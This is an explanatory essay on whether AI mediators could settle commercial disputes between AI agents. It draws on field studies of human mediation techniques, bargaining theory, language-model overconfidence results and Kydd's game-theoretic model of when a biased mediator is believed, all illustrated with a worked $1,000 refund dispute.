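# Can AI mediators settle disputes between AI agents? What the evidence from human mediation shows

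## Mediation, and what a dispute between AI agents is

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps the two sides of a dispute reach their own agreement. The mediator may carry messages, ask each side what it needs and suggest terms, but either side can reject them. People use mediation for divorces, unpaid invoices, labour disputes and wars. AI agents are AI systems that act and negotiate on someone's behalf. They now buy and sell for people and firms, and some of those dealings end in dispute. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the principal bears the result. It is still unclear whether an AI mediator could settle disputes between such agents, and most of the relevant evidence comes from human mediators working with human disputants.

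The Singapore Convention, a 2018 UN treaty on the enforcement of mediated settlements, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". *Notes on Mediation* (UNCITRAL, 2021), published by the UN's commission on international trade law, describes the usual procedure. The parties normally choose the mediator and decide which issues to discuss, and they may leave at any time. The mediator meets them together or separately. A confidential meeting with one party is called a caucus, and the mediator may not pass on anything a party asks it to keep confidential. The mediator can recommend terms if the parties want. An agreement that ends the dispute is a settlement, whether or not it is fair or lasting. If talks end without one, the result is an impasse.

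Negotiation is mediation without the third party. In arbitration, the third party hears both sides and issues a ruling that binds them. The Australian Attorney-General's Department, in *International commercial mediation*, also separates mediation from arbitration by who decides the outcome, and groups arbitrators with judges. Contracts often provide for mediation first and then arbitration. UNCITRAL notes that many jurisdictions bar a mediator from later arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree. The rule makes sense because few people would admit a weakness to someone who may later rule on it.

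Another alternative in online commerce is an automatic refund rule, under which a platform might return a buyer's fee whenever no file arrives by the deadline. This is fast and costs almost nothing, and where a machine can check the condition for a refund, there may be little left to mediate. It works poorly when a file arrives on time but is only half usable, or when the supplier offers to redo the work.

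### Agents that already trade

Language-model agents now search for goods, negotiate over them and pay for them with little or no human involvement, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of trading rules (Aldridge, 2026). The volume of this trade is hard to judge. ICTbusiness' *120 Million AI Pay Transactions in a Single Week* reports that Ant Group counted more than 120 million transactions through Alipay's AI Pay in one week of February 2026. But these are payments, and handling a payment is a much smaller task than bargaining over a price. According to State of AI's *Agentic commerce*, purchases that an agent completes from start to finish are a small fraction of sales.

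At least one trial of trade with agents on both sides is well documented. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic set up a one-week marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with its Claude models representing both buyers and sellers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, without human input at any step, for a total of just over $4,000. The deals averaged about $22 and were between colleagues, so the trial shows that agents can close sales but provides very little evidence about what happens when a sale goes wrong.

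A dispute between agents begins when one side's agent claims a refund or a repeat of the work and the other side's agent refuses. Much of the 2026 discussion is instead about disputes between a principal and its own agent. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), bankers discussed the difficulty that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Payment protocols help only in part. Google's protocol records the information each participant received, but does not help when an agent buys something its principal never approved, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A mediator between two agents cannot resolve a dispute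 between a principal and its agent, but it can still face one, because a principal who dislikes a settlement may say that the agent had no authority to make it.

### A worked example

Suppose a buyer's agent pays a supplier $1,000 to clean a set of customer records. The returned file is unusable, and the buyer's agent asks for the fee back. The supplier's agent says the input data were corrupt. Their contract requires arbitration, which would cost each side $200 whoever wins, and the arbitrator will award either the whole fee or nothing.

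If the buyer puts its chance of winning at 70%, arbitration is worth 0.7 × $1,000 − $200 = $500 to it, and it should accept nothing less. That figure is its reservation value, the worst terms it would accept rather than turn to its alternative. If the supplier puts the buyer's chance at 40%, it expects arbitration to cost it 0.4 × $1,000 + $200 = $600, and it will pay up to that amount to avoid it. Any payment between $500 and $600 is then better for both sides than arbitration.

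If the supplier instead puts the buyer's chance at 20% and nothing else changes, it will pay at most $400. No payment satisfies both sides, so the case goes to arbitration, even though arbitration costs them $400 in total. If the two sides had agreed that the odds were even, the buyer would have taken as little as $300 and the supplier would have paid as much as $700.

If *b* is the buyer's estimate of its own chance of winning and *s* is the supplier's estimate of the buyer's chance, a deal exists when 1,000*b* − 200 ≤ 1,000*s* + 200, or *b* − *s* ≤ 0.4. The buyer's estimate can exceed the supplier's by up to 40 percentage points and there will still be terms that both prefer to arbitration. This maximum gap equals their joint costs divided by the sum at stake, so it shrinks as arbitration gets cheaper. With an automated arbitrator at $20 a side, it would be 4 points. More disputes would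 then end in a ruling, though each ruling would waste less money.

The arithmetic assumes that neither side minds risk and that each pays its own costs. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, the buyer at 70% would need at least $580 and the supplier at 40% would pay at most $560, so the two could no longer make a deal in the first version.

### Why bargaining fails when a deal exists

Costly conflict is a puzzle because avoiding the cost leaves room for an agreement that both sides should prefer. The political scientist James Fearon posed this puzzle for states in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) and found essentially two answers that hold for fully rational parties. They may have private information, which the other side lacks, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. People also fail to agree for less rational reasons, such as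 hostility and misjudgement. Mnookin, a lawyer, lists four barriers in *Why Negotiations Fail* (1993): strategic behaviour, conflicts between principals and those who negotiate for them, errors of thinking, and reactive devaluation, which means valuing an offer less because an opponent made it. He also suggests how a neutral third party might help with each.

Private information can prevent agreement in the first version of the $1,000 dispute, even though a deal is possible. The buyer's agent does not know that the supplier would go to $600, so it might demand $650 in the hope of a better deal, while the supplier's agent holds at $450 for the same reason. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, in which a more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but costs more if it is. Disclosing their limits would solve the problem, but as Yang and Nyarko (2026) point out in *LLM Information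 Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, both sides share the gains from disclosure while only the side that discloses risks being exploited.

AI agents face the same difficulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that better models may not remove it, because it comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill. Aldridge cites the underlying theorem, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no trading procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade while giving both sides reason to take part and report truthfully. The theorem does not assume that the parties are human. Early tests with AI agents are consistent with it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), large gaps in information between two bargaining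 agents led to exploitation, and moderate gaps could stop trade altogether.

Software agents might have one option that people lack. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study computer agents that are transparent to one another and can reveal private information on condition that the other side does not use it against them. In theory, this allows efficient agreements that the agents could not otherwise reach. But each side must be able to inspect the other, and two firms in a dispute have good reason to keep their agents' instructions secret.

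Doubt about whether a promise will be kept can undo a deal after the terms look settled. Say the supplier is short of cash and offers to pay in a month. If the buyer puts the chance of payment at 80% and would have no further remedy, even the supplier's best offer of $600 is worth only $480 to the buyer, less than its $500 minimum. AI agents can face the same problem. An agent can promise a refund that its principal later blocks, or agree to redo a job on a system that its principal then shuts down. Escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money until the terms are met, would deal with the blocked refund but perhaps not the shutdown.

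Of the causes of failure, misjudgement has the most striking figures for AI agents. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten language models and privately asked each model after every speech how likely it was to win. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so average confidence should be 50%. Instead, it started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both models put their own chance of winning above 75%.

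Overconfidence at that level would prevent a settlement in the $1,000 dispute. If the buyer and supplier each think they have a 75% chance of winning, their estimates of the buyer's chance are 75% and 25%. That gap is 50 points, and they can't settle if it exceeds 40. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50% and rose only to 57.1%. Two disputants at 57.1% would be about 14 points apart, well within the 40-point limit. A mediator might therefore help just by stating the odds credibly, although the odds in a real case are rarely known. The models date from early 2025 and were only trying to win a debate, so current agents with money at stake may be overconfident by a different amount.

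An AI agent can behave like an angry party without feeling anger, since its principal can tell it to concede nothing, and a model can imitate the tone of the quarrels in its training data. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) cast an AI system as the buyer in a refund dispute to produce quarrels that would need a mediator. This doesn't tell us whether an apology would calm such an agent, as it might calm a person. Mnookin's barrier between principals and their negotiators seems a more likely source of stubbornness than hostility. An agent told to "recover the full fee" may turn down $550 that its principal would gladly have taken.

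### Three settings for an AI mediator

Experiments with AI mediators differ in who the parties are and who has the last word, and the difference affects what a success means.

In one setting, the mediator works between people. Yang and Nyarko had pairs of participants negotiate the sale of a web domain. A language model then interviewed each person confidentially and proposed better terms, which took effect only if both accepted. The parties knew their own interests and gave their own consent. But they had already reached a deal, so there was no dispute for the model to settle. The refund experiment is a hybrid, in which a human seller faced an AI buyer that acted on no one's behalf. It can show how a mediator affects the seller, but the buyer's consent was part of the experimental setup.

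In another setting, the parties are agents whose principals must approve the terms, a step called ratification. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes an airline whose agent looks for hotel rooms after a disruption, exchanges offers and requests approval within a delegated budget. The paper stresses that an agent's acceptance does not by itself prove that its organisation is bound. The same problem arises in human mediation, where UNCITRAL advises a party whose settlement needs the consent of a board or an insurer to say so at the outset. In the $1,000 dispute, a supplier's agent that expects the buyer's principal to ask for another $50 has reason to hold back $50 during the negotiation. The value of any settlement between the agents also depends on how likely both principals are to sign it.

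In the remaining setting, the agents have full authority to settle, as in Anthropic's marketplace. The principals don't approve the settlement afterwards, so they can't reject a bad one. If the buyer's agent settles for $450, the settlement stands even if its principal would have done better to hold out for $500 or arbitrate. Agreement between the agents is therefore weak evidence of success, and the principals' results have to be measured separately.

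The word "mediator" has another meaning in game theory. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace where agents may hand a trade to a "mediator" that follows a rule proposed in advance. For example, the rule might be to carry out the trade if both sides delegate and cancel it if only one does. Once both have delegated, neither can back out. This kind of mediator, a delegation mediator, can remove the fear that the other side will take the goods and not pay, but the parties give up the right to refuse, which a party to ordinary mediation keeps until it signs.

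### What evidence would answer the question

The most direct test would randomly assign real disputes between agents acting for real principals to an AI mediator or to unassisted negotiation. A third group should receive only a neutral estimate of the odds, since that alone might produce much of the benefit of mediation. Researchers would need to record each side's reservation value before the talks. Otherwise, when talks failed, they could not tell whether there had been terms both sides would have accepted. In the $1,000 dispute, an impasse looks the same from outside in either case. Researchers would also have to follow up to learn whether the principals ratified the terms and carried them out, and whether each did better than it could have expected from arbitration.

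Evidence from people can fill part of the gap, but a finding applies to AI agents only if the mechanism behind it also operates between them. Suppose private meetings with a mediator raise settlement rates. The reason might be that an angry person softens once somebody has listened, in which case the finding is of little use for predicting how two software agents will behave. But if the meetings work because each side will tell a mediator the limit it hides from its opponent, the finding may well carry over, provided the agents have limits to hide and the mediator can keep a secret.

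## Field studies of what mediators do and whether cases settle

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared cases in which mediators took a particular action, such as proposing a figure, with cases in which they did not. The American Bar Association set up a task force to collect this work and find out which actions help. The task force identified 91 articles and reports and could use 47 of them (Wissler, 2017, *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*). Thirteen of the 47 covered general civil lawsuits, eight covered divorce and other family cases, and seven covered bargaining between unions and employers. Most of the rest covered small claims, community quarrels and employment complaints. Five were simulations in which people played the disputants.

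The parties met in person in all 47 studies, so the evidence doesn't cover mediation by text message, let alone mediation in which software replaces the people. The research is also old. Welsh says in *What Do We Know About Best Practices in Mediation?* that nearly two thirds of it dates from before 2000, and that any mediator who now calls an approach "best practice" based on it is over-claiming.

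The task force sorted mediators' actions into seven categories: pressing the parties, giving opinions or recommendations, asking the parties for their own solutions, attending to emotions, managing the process (including building rapport and setting the agenda), holding caucuses before the mediation, and holding them during it. The counts below come from Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, which splits two of the categories further. "Settlement" includes related outcomes, such as whether the parties went back to court. A study with different results for, say, union and management negotiators appears in more than one column.

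| What the mediator does | Settlement: worse | Settlement: no effect | Settlement: better | Parties' views: worse | Parties' views: no effect | Parties' views: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses or directs | 5 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Recommends, suggests or evaluates | 2 | 21 | 19 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Asks the parties for solutions | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attends to emotions and relationships | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
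| Tries to reduce hostility | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Builds rapport, shows empathy, praises | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Structures the issues and agenda | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Manages the process in other ways | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Caucuses before mediation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Caucuses during mediation | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

### Pressure and opinions

Pressing means urging the parties to concede, telling them that their position is unrealistic, or threatening to end the mediation. It sometimes works, but the parties seldom like it. In labour disputes that Kochan and Jick studied in 1978, when mediators were more aggressive, the two sides resolved a larger share of the issues and held back fewer concessions, though results were not better on every measure. The only favourable finding about the parties' views of pressing came from a simulated quarrel between roommates.

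Wall, Dunne and Chan-Serafin (2011) compared three styles of mediation in civil lawsuits. Pressing mediators pushed the parties hard to change their positions, evaluative mediators assessed the strengths and weaknesses of each side's case, and neutral mediators did neither. Settlement was most likely with the evaluative style and least likely with the neutral one. Satisfaction was highest with neutral mediators and lowest with pressing ones, although the statistical test only compared neutral mediators with the other two groups combined. These results suggest that a mediator who wants settlements should assess each side's case before pressing the parties, and should expect lower satisfaction with either approach than with neutral mediation.

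The state of the dispute also matters. Lim and Carnevale (1990) studied a mixture of disputes, nearly half of them about labour. A pressing style was associated with more settlement when the parties were hostile and less when they were not. In Hiltrop (1989), a mediator's threat to quit was also associated with more settlement between hostile parties, but with less when their positions were already close, perhaps because parties about to agree don't need a threat.

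Giving opinions is the most studied category of mediator action, with 25 studies on settlement alone. The mediator may recommend a particular settlement, suggest several options or evaluate the case, such as by predicting what a court would do. Evaluation has the weakest record of the three, with eight findings of more settlement, 12 of no effect and one of less. Hensler (2001) compared four courts and found that when mediators put a value on the case, settlement was more likely in one, less likely in another and unchanged in the other two.

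Klerman and Klerman (2015) studied one mediator of employment cases who often ended with a "mediator's proposal". She proposed terms that she thought both sides would accept, and each side answered her in confidence. Settlement was more likely when she did this. In the $1,000 dispute over customer records, a mediator could propose $550. The supplier could accept without revealing to the buyer that it would pay that much, provided the mediator kept its answer secret if the buyer refused. The comparison is rough, though, because she made a proposal in 90% of her cases and made none when she expected the parties to settle on their own or thought they were very far apart.

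Lawyers and their clients can react differently to the same action. In a 2002 study of civil lawsuits, Wissler found that when mediators suggested options, lawyers thought the process fairer while clients felt more pressure to settle. When mediators recommended a particular settlement, clients thought the process less fair and the lawyers' view did not change. Like an AI agent, a lawyer in a mediation negotiates for somebody else who bears the result. A mediator could therefore satisfy both agents and still annoy the principals who have to approve the terms.

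### Questions, feelings and agendas

Asking the parties for their own solutions had the fewest negative findings of any kind of action in the review, with none on settlement or on anyone's views. Zubek and colleagues (1992) studied community mediation of disputes, including small claims and family quarrels. When mediators challenged the disputants to come up with new ideas or posed problems for them to solve, settlement was more likely and the parties achieved more of their joint goals, but their satisfaction did not change. However, only five studies tested this kind of action, and five studies are less likely than 25 to turn up a negative finding.

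Attending to emotions means asking the parties how they feel or exploring what lies behind the conflict. Kressel and colleagues (1994) compared two styles of mediation in custody cases with extremely high conflict. Some mediators focused on settlement and made early, insistent proposals. Others proposed terms only after asking the parents about the sources of the conflict and the constraints each of them faced. The second style produced more settlements, and fewer of its cases went back to court. It is hard to tell how much of this success had to do with feelings, because a mediator who asks why a father keeps missing Friday pick-ups may calm the mother or may just learn that he works until seven.

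In a study of divorce mediation by Slaikeu and colleagues (1985), settlement was less likely when mediators spent more time on disclosures of feelings. Of six findings on direct attempts to control hostility, two were positive, two were negative, and two showed no effect.

The process category includes actions as varied as building trust, showing empathy, praising the parties, setting an agenda and summarising what people have said. Rapport and empathy mostly helped or made no difference. Kimsey, Fuller and McKinney (1993) simulated a business dispute on a campus and varied how the mediator listened. Empathic listening, which responds to emotional signals, led to more settlements than listening only to understand and remember. But it did no better than critical listening, in which the mediator analyses whether the arguments hold up. This is mildly encouraging for AI mediators, because software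 can check an argument.

Agenda-setting also seems useful, depending on how the mediator does it. In labour disputes, Hiltrop (1989) found that settlement was more likely when mediators proposed splitting off some issues for a partial deal. It was less likely when they started with the hardest issue, bundled several issues into a package or asked the parties for their bottom lines. This last result casts doubt on the idea that a mediator can simply ask each side for its reservation value. Negotiators may exaggerate their limits and then feel bound by them. Alternatively, mediators may ask only when the talks are already stuck, in which case asking did no harm.

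### Caucuses before and during mediation

A mediator can meet each party alone, in a caucus, before bringing the parties together. Only three studies in the review tested these early caucuses. A large one, *Caucus with Care* (Swaab and Brett, 2007), analysed 1,381 labour and family mediations in the Netherlands. When mediators used the caucuses to build trust, settlement was more likely and less conflict remained afterwards. When they used them to get the parties to accept proposals, settlement rose in family disputes and fell in labour disputes, with no overall effect. In employment cases, Swaab (2009) found that caucuses used to build trust raised settlement and those used to get a proposal accepted lowered it.

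The Dutch data call for some caution because the mediators themselves rated how much conflict there was before and after. They also held early caucuses least often when conflict was high, so these caucuses may look good partly because they took place in easier cases. Swaab and Brett adjusted for the initial level of conflict, but they used the mediators' ratings to do so.

Caucuses held during the mediation have a poorer record. They were associated with higher settlement rates in three studies, all of bargaining between unions and employers. In two of these, by Hiltrop, the mediators met the sides both separately and together and carried messages between them. In construction, community, custody and employment cases, caucusing had no effect on settlement. Welsh points out that nobody had tested its effect in large commercial disputes.

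The labour exception is interesting because union and management negotiators are experienced representatives who, like AI agents, bargain for people outside the room. A negotiator may be able to tell a mediator privately what would be acceptable when saying so openly would weaken their position or anger the members. The studies didn't test this explanation, and one of the three found the effect only for union negotiators.

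### Why the results disagree

The studies are hard to compare partly because researchers used the same words for different things. Wissler notes that one study's "pressing" style included actions that other studies split into two styles, pressing and evaluative. Some researchers compared pressure with case evaluation, while others compared it with little or no pressure. "Settlement" could mean a full agreement, a partial one or a favourable opinion of the agreement.

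Small samples are another likely reason for the many findings of no effect. Suppose an action raises the settlement rate from 50% to 60%. A study with 100 cases in each group would detect the difference, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, only about 30% of the time, so ten such studies would typically produce seven reports of no effect. A study with 400 cases in each group would detect it about 80% of the time. The review could not correct for this because the original studies rarely reported the size of their effects. Wissler and Weiner (2017), in *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?*, also say that the task force gave every study equal weight, regardless of rigor. The table is therefore a rough guide to what can happen, and dividing one column by another does not give a probability of success.

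A deeper problem is that mediators choose what to do after seeing the case. In a hypothetical court with 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, pressure raises the settlement rate from 80% to 90% in easy cases and from 30% to 40% in hard ones. Mediators apply pressure in 20 of the easy cases and 80 of the hard ones. Of the 100 cases with pressure, 50 settle (18 easy and 32 hard). Of the 100 without it, 70 settle (64 easy and 6 hard). Pressure therefore appears to lower the settlement rate by 20 percentage points, even though it raises the rate by ten points in both kinds of case.

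In one of the worst results for pressure, Zubek and colleagues found that community disputes were less likely to settle when mediators pressed harder, even after adjusting for how difficult each case looked at the start. They thought stubborn disputants caused both the pressure and the failure to settle. The choice of cases can also make a technique look more effective than it is. Wall and Rude (1991) found more settlement when a judge was more assertive, but that judge called settlement conferences only in cases where he expected them to be productive. Data on wars have the same problem, since mediators don't take on conflicts at random.

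Randomly assigning mediation techniques would solve most of these problems, but courts are reluctant to do it, and a human mediator can't follow a script while responding sensibly to what people say. Simulations allow more control, including over whether a mediator appears biased, but the participants have little at stake. Mediation between AI agents would be much easier to study, because a researcher could run the same dispute hundreds of times and change only one sentence in the mediator's instructions.

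### The Maryland court studies

Two of the most detailed studies in the review come from courts in Maryland. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), from the state's Administrative Office of the Courts, covers smaller civil claims, and Charkoudian's *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016) covers custody. The researchers used statistics to group mediators' actions that tended to occur together. In the custody cases, the four groups were: reflecting the parents' feelings and interests, eliciting their solutions, offering the mediator's own views, and directing, which included taking one parent's side on a point and telling parents how to behave. The analyses adjusted for the parties' hostility and their attitudes before mediation, which most older studies did not.

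Eliciting solutions was associated with the best results. Cases in both courts were more likely to settle when mediators did more of it. Parties in the civil cases were also less likely to return to court within a year to enforce the outcome, and those in the custody cases were more likely to obtain a consent order, which gives an agreement the force of a court order. The results for reflecting feelings were mixed. Custody cases were less likely to settle when mediators did more of it, but the agreements that parents did reach fitted their circumstances better, and the parents were more likely to think they could work together.

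Some drawbacks appeared only later. In the custody cases, how much mediators directed the parents made no difference to settlement, but parents whose mediators directed more later filed more hostile motions. In the civil cases, mediators who offered more opinions and solutions got the same ratings as others on the day of the mediation. Months later, their parties were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to think it was working. Most studies in the review stopped at about the time the parties signed an agreement, so they would have missed both effects.

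In the Maryland civil cases, parties who spent more of the time in caucus felt more pressure from the mediator, were less satisfied and were more likely to return to court for enforcement. Resolution Systems Institute, which publishes research on court mediation, concludes from the Maryland research that more caucusing leads to poorer outcomes overall, but this causal claim may be too strong. Welton and colleagues (1992) found that community mediators caucused more in difficult cases, and the Maryland adjustments may not have captured everything that makes a case difficult. The custody results were mixed. Parents who spent longer in caucus thought it less likely that they could work with the other parent, but they were more likely to feel that the mediator respected them and did not take sides.

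Maryland also has a better test of whether mediation is worthwhile. In Charkoudian's *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016), small-claims parties were randomly offered mediation on the day of trial. The journal article *What Difference Does ADR Make?* reports better attitudes between the parties after mediation or a settlement conference than after trial. Cases that settled this way were also less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. However, only the offer was random, so the people who settled may have been more likely to pay anyway.

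### How a mediation begins

Later research has focused on how mediations begin. Traditionally the parties started together in a joint session, but many mediators now start with separate caucuses. Before the pandemic, Wissler and Hinshaw surveyed more than 1,000 civil and family mediators in eight US states. According to Colorado Lawyer (2022), 64% of the family mediators held an initial joint session with the parties and their lawyers.

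Before any adjustment, the two openings led to different results, especially in civil cases. Most of the differences shrank or disappeared when Wissler and Hinshaw (2024), in *Comparing Joint Session and Caucus Outcomes*, adjusted for how much the participants had discussed and for features of the case and the mediator. What people talked about seems to have mattered more than whether they were in the same room. Disputants who spent some time together were still more likely to repair their relationship at least a little, though this difference also shrank.

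Joint sessions were also calmer than their reputation suggests. *CPR Awards*, a summary of the article on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, reports that anger or contentiousness rose in only 3% to 6% of initial joint sessions. Disputants made inflammatory remarks in about half of the sessions in family cases and fewer than a quarter of those in civil cases.

In civil cases, discussing the substance of the dispute was associated with less anger in joint sessions and more anger in caucuses, according to the last article from the survey, Indisputably's *Participant Actions and Intermediate Outcomes in Initial Joint Sessions and Initial Caucuses*. Such discussion was also more closely linked to the exchange of new information in joint sessions than in caucuses. These findings rest on mediators' own reports, and mediators are not the best judges of whether a party left angry. But the link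 between joint discussion and new information might well apply to agents. If both sides receive the same statement at the same time, neither has to wonder what the mediator told the other.

### Which techniques could work on agents

The seven categories include techniques that change what the parties know or how they organise their talks, and techniques that change how the parties feel. An AI agent could benefit from the first kind. It may have no feelings for the second kind to change, although its principal does.

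Case evaluation works mainly by giving the parties information. In the $1,000 dispute, two agents that each put their own chance of winning at 75% were too far apart to settle. If a credible evaluation lowered each estimate to 65%, the buyer would accept $450 and the supplier would pay up to $550. Even an inexact evaluation can therefore make a deal possible. The modest field record for evaluation is still a reason for caution, because human parties often seem to keep their own opinion after hearing the mediator's.

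A confidential proposal also works through information, and splitting off issues works through structure, so neither requires the parties to feel anything. Most of what mediators do when they ask for solutions doesn't either, although it may help agents less than it helps people. A person may not have thought of an alternative to a refund, while an agent can list 20 in a few seconds. Asking would still be useful if the agent's instructions mentioned only the refund and nobody had asked it to look further.

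By contrast, empathy, praise and a chance to let off steam are unlikely to have much effect on AI agents. Telling the buyer's agent that its frustration is understandable, for example, is unlikely to change what it will accept. But the agent's principal may really be frustrated, and has to live with the settlement and sometimes approve it, so the findings on the parties' views are relevant to whether the principal will approve. The people in those studies, however, had sat through the mediation themselves. A principal who receives only a summary from an agent gets little of any benefit from the mediator's empathy, so a mediator that wants the principal's goodwill may have to address the principal directly.

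Mediators can put pressure on a party through information and incentives or through emotion. Reminding a party that arbitration will cost it $200 gives it information, and a threat to walk away changes what it can expect if it refuses. Criticism works, if at all, by making people uncomfortable. Field studies usually combine these tactics in one score, so we can't tell from them which part of the effect would carry over to AI agents.

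Research on negotiators who represent others is a better guide to disputes between AI agents than research on divorcing couples. Bartunek, Benton and Keys (1975) simulated a labour negotiation and varied how accountable the negotiators were to the people they represented. When accountability was high, negotiators reached more agreements if the mediator suggested a compromise or taught them to paraphrase each other than if the mediator only called a break. When accountability was low, the mediator's approach made no difference. An AI agent that has to justify its result to a principal is in a similar position to the highly accountable negotiators, and a mediator's suggestion could give it a reason for conceding, one its principal would accept.

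Hiltrop's labour studies also found that settlement was more likely when mediators helped negotiators deal with their constituents or asked negotiators to take a possible agreement back to those constituents. Timing may matter. Karim and Pegnetter (1983) found less settlement on the management side when mediators suggested that negotiators review their needs with their constituents, which is a much vaguer request than asking them to present actual terms. This suggests that agents should consult their principals about a specific draft, such as $525 payable on Friday.

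Caucuses are the hardest technique to classify. Caucuses held to build trust may help by calming people, which would do little for an agent, or by getting each side to tell the mediator what it hides from its opponent, which could work on agents too. The Dutch data fit both explanations because the mediators recorded the purpose of the caucuses but not what the parties disclosed.

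## Game theory on when a mediator is believed and what it can add

If private meetings with a mediator help by getting information from one side to the other, each side must tell the mediator something true, and the other side must believe what the mediator passes on. Game theorists have studied both steps, mostly in models of war. In these models, two sides divide something of value, and if they cannot agree they fight, which wastes part of it. For AI agents in a commercial dispute, the equivalent of a fight is arbitration.

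### Kydd's model of a mediator with its own information

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) uses two warnings to argue that a party has more reason to trust a mediator who sympathises with it. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's leader that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but the leader answered, "The British won't fight," and the mediation failed. In 1999 Russia warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Haig sympathised with Britain, while Russia sympathised with Serbia, so on Kydd's account only Milosevic had reason to trust the mediator. Two cases can't prove this, and not everyone agrees that the threat of invasion moved Milosevic.

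The model has four steps. Chance sets side B's cost of fighting, which only B knows. The mediator receives a signal of whether this cost is high or low, and the signal is right more often than not. The mediator then tells side A something about B, which may be true or false. Finally, A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. A high cost makes B weak, meaning that it will accept a poor deal. The mediator's message is cheap talk, which means that it costs nothing to send and A cannot verify it. The mediator also bears a cost if there is a fight. Kydd calls the mediator biased towards A if it also prefers A to get a larger share, and unbiased if it doesn't care who gets what.

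In a simplified case, A and B are dividing 100 points. A can demand 50, which B always accepts, or 80, which a weak B accepts and a strong B fights. A fight leaves A with 30. A thinks B is weak with probability 0.6, so demanding 80 is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 points on average. Since this is more than 50, A demands 80, and the two sides fight 40% of the time.

Now a mediator joins, and its information about B is right 90% of the time. If the mediator is honest and A believes it, A demands 80 after hearing "weak" and 50 after hearing "strong". A and B fight only when B is strong and the mediator mistakes B for weak, which happens 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of the time. A's average rises to 65.4 points.

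However, a mediator that wants only peace will not be honest. Even when its information suggests that B is weak, there is a 6.9% chance that B is strong. If it reports "weak", A demands 80, and they fight if B is strong. If it reports "strong", A demands 50 and nobody fights. The mediator therefore reports "strong" whatever it has learned. A knows this and ignores the report, so the chance of a fight returns to 40%.

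A mediator that shares A's interests has no such temptation. Demanding 80 is worth 76.6 points to A when the mediator's information suggests that B is weak, but only 37.1 when it suggests that B is strong, so the mediator wants A to demand 80 in the first case and settle for 50 in the second. It therefore says "strong" only when it believes B is strong, so A can trust the warning.

A slight bias towards A may be enough. If the mediator counts a fight as a loss of 20 points, it will be honest as long as it values each point A gains at more than about 0.05 points of its own. If it counts a fight as a loss of 100 points, the threshold rises to 0.26. The more a mediator wants to avoid a fight, the more it has to favour A before A can believe it. Kydd also finds an upper limit on this bias, because a mediator that cared more about A's share than A does, and did not bear A's costs of fighting,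 might urge A to hold out against a strong opponent.

### What the model leaves out

The argument assumes that the mediator can be wrong. A mediator that was always right could report that B is weak without risking a fight, so one that cared only about peace would have no reason to lie (though no reason to be honest either). The argument also assumes that A knows what the mediator wants. An AI mediator's goals depend on instructions and training that A's side may never see.

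Even honest information is sometimes useless. If A initially thinks the chance that B is strong is less than one in seven, a 90% accurate warning will not change its demand. This is a problem for AI agents if they are as overconfident in disputes as language models have been in debates.

Kydd notes that suitable mediators are rare, because someone close enough to one party to be trusted by it may know little about the other. Haig could judge British intentions well because he had long dealt with British officials, but those ties made him useless to Argentina. Similarly, a mediator run by a buyers' marketplace may be able to persuade a buyer's agent to lower its demand, but it may not know much about the supplier. One mediator also cannot favour both parties when the only issue is the size of a refund, but if they are also arguing about a deadline, it might favour the buyer on one issue and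 the supplier on the other.

The model covers only one tactic, and Kydd acknowledges that mediators do much else, such as making proposals and setting agendas. The result also depends on how bias is defined. A similar model by Rauchhaus defines bias differently and favours impartial mediators.

### How a neutral mediator can earn belief

A mediator doesn't need to be biased to be believed if its evidence is verifiable. Suppose its information about B comes as a document that it can show but not forge, such as a server log from the time of the disputed work. A mediator that cares only about peace will show A any document that makes B look strong and hold back any that makes B look weak. But A can expect this and take silence as a sign that B is weak. A then demands 50 when it sees a document and 80 when it doesn't, so the chance of a fight is 4%, the same as with an honest mediator.

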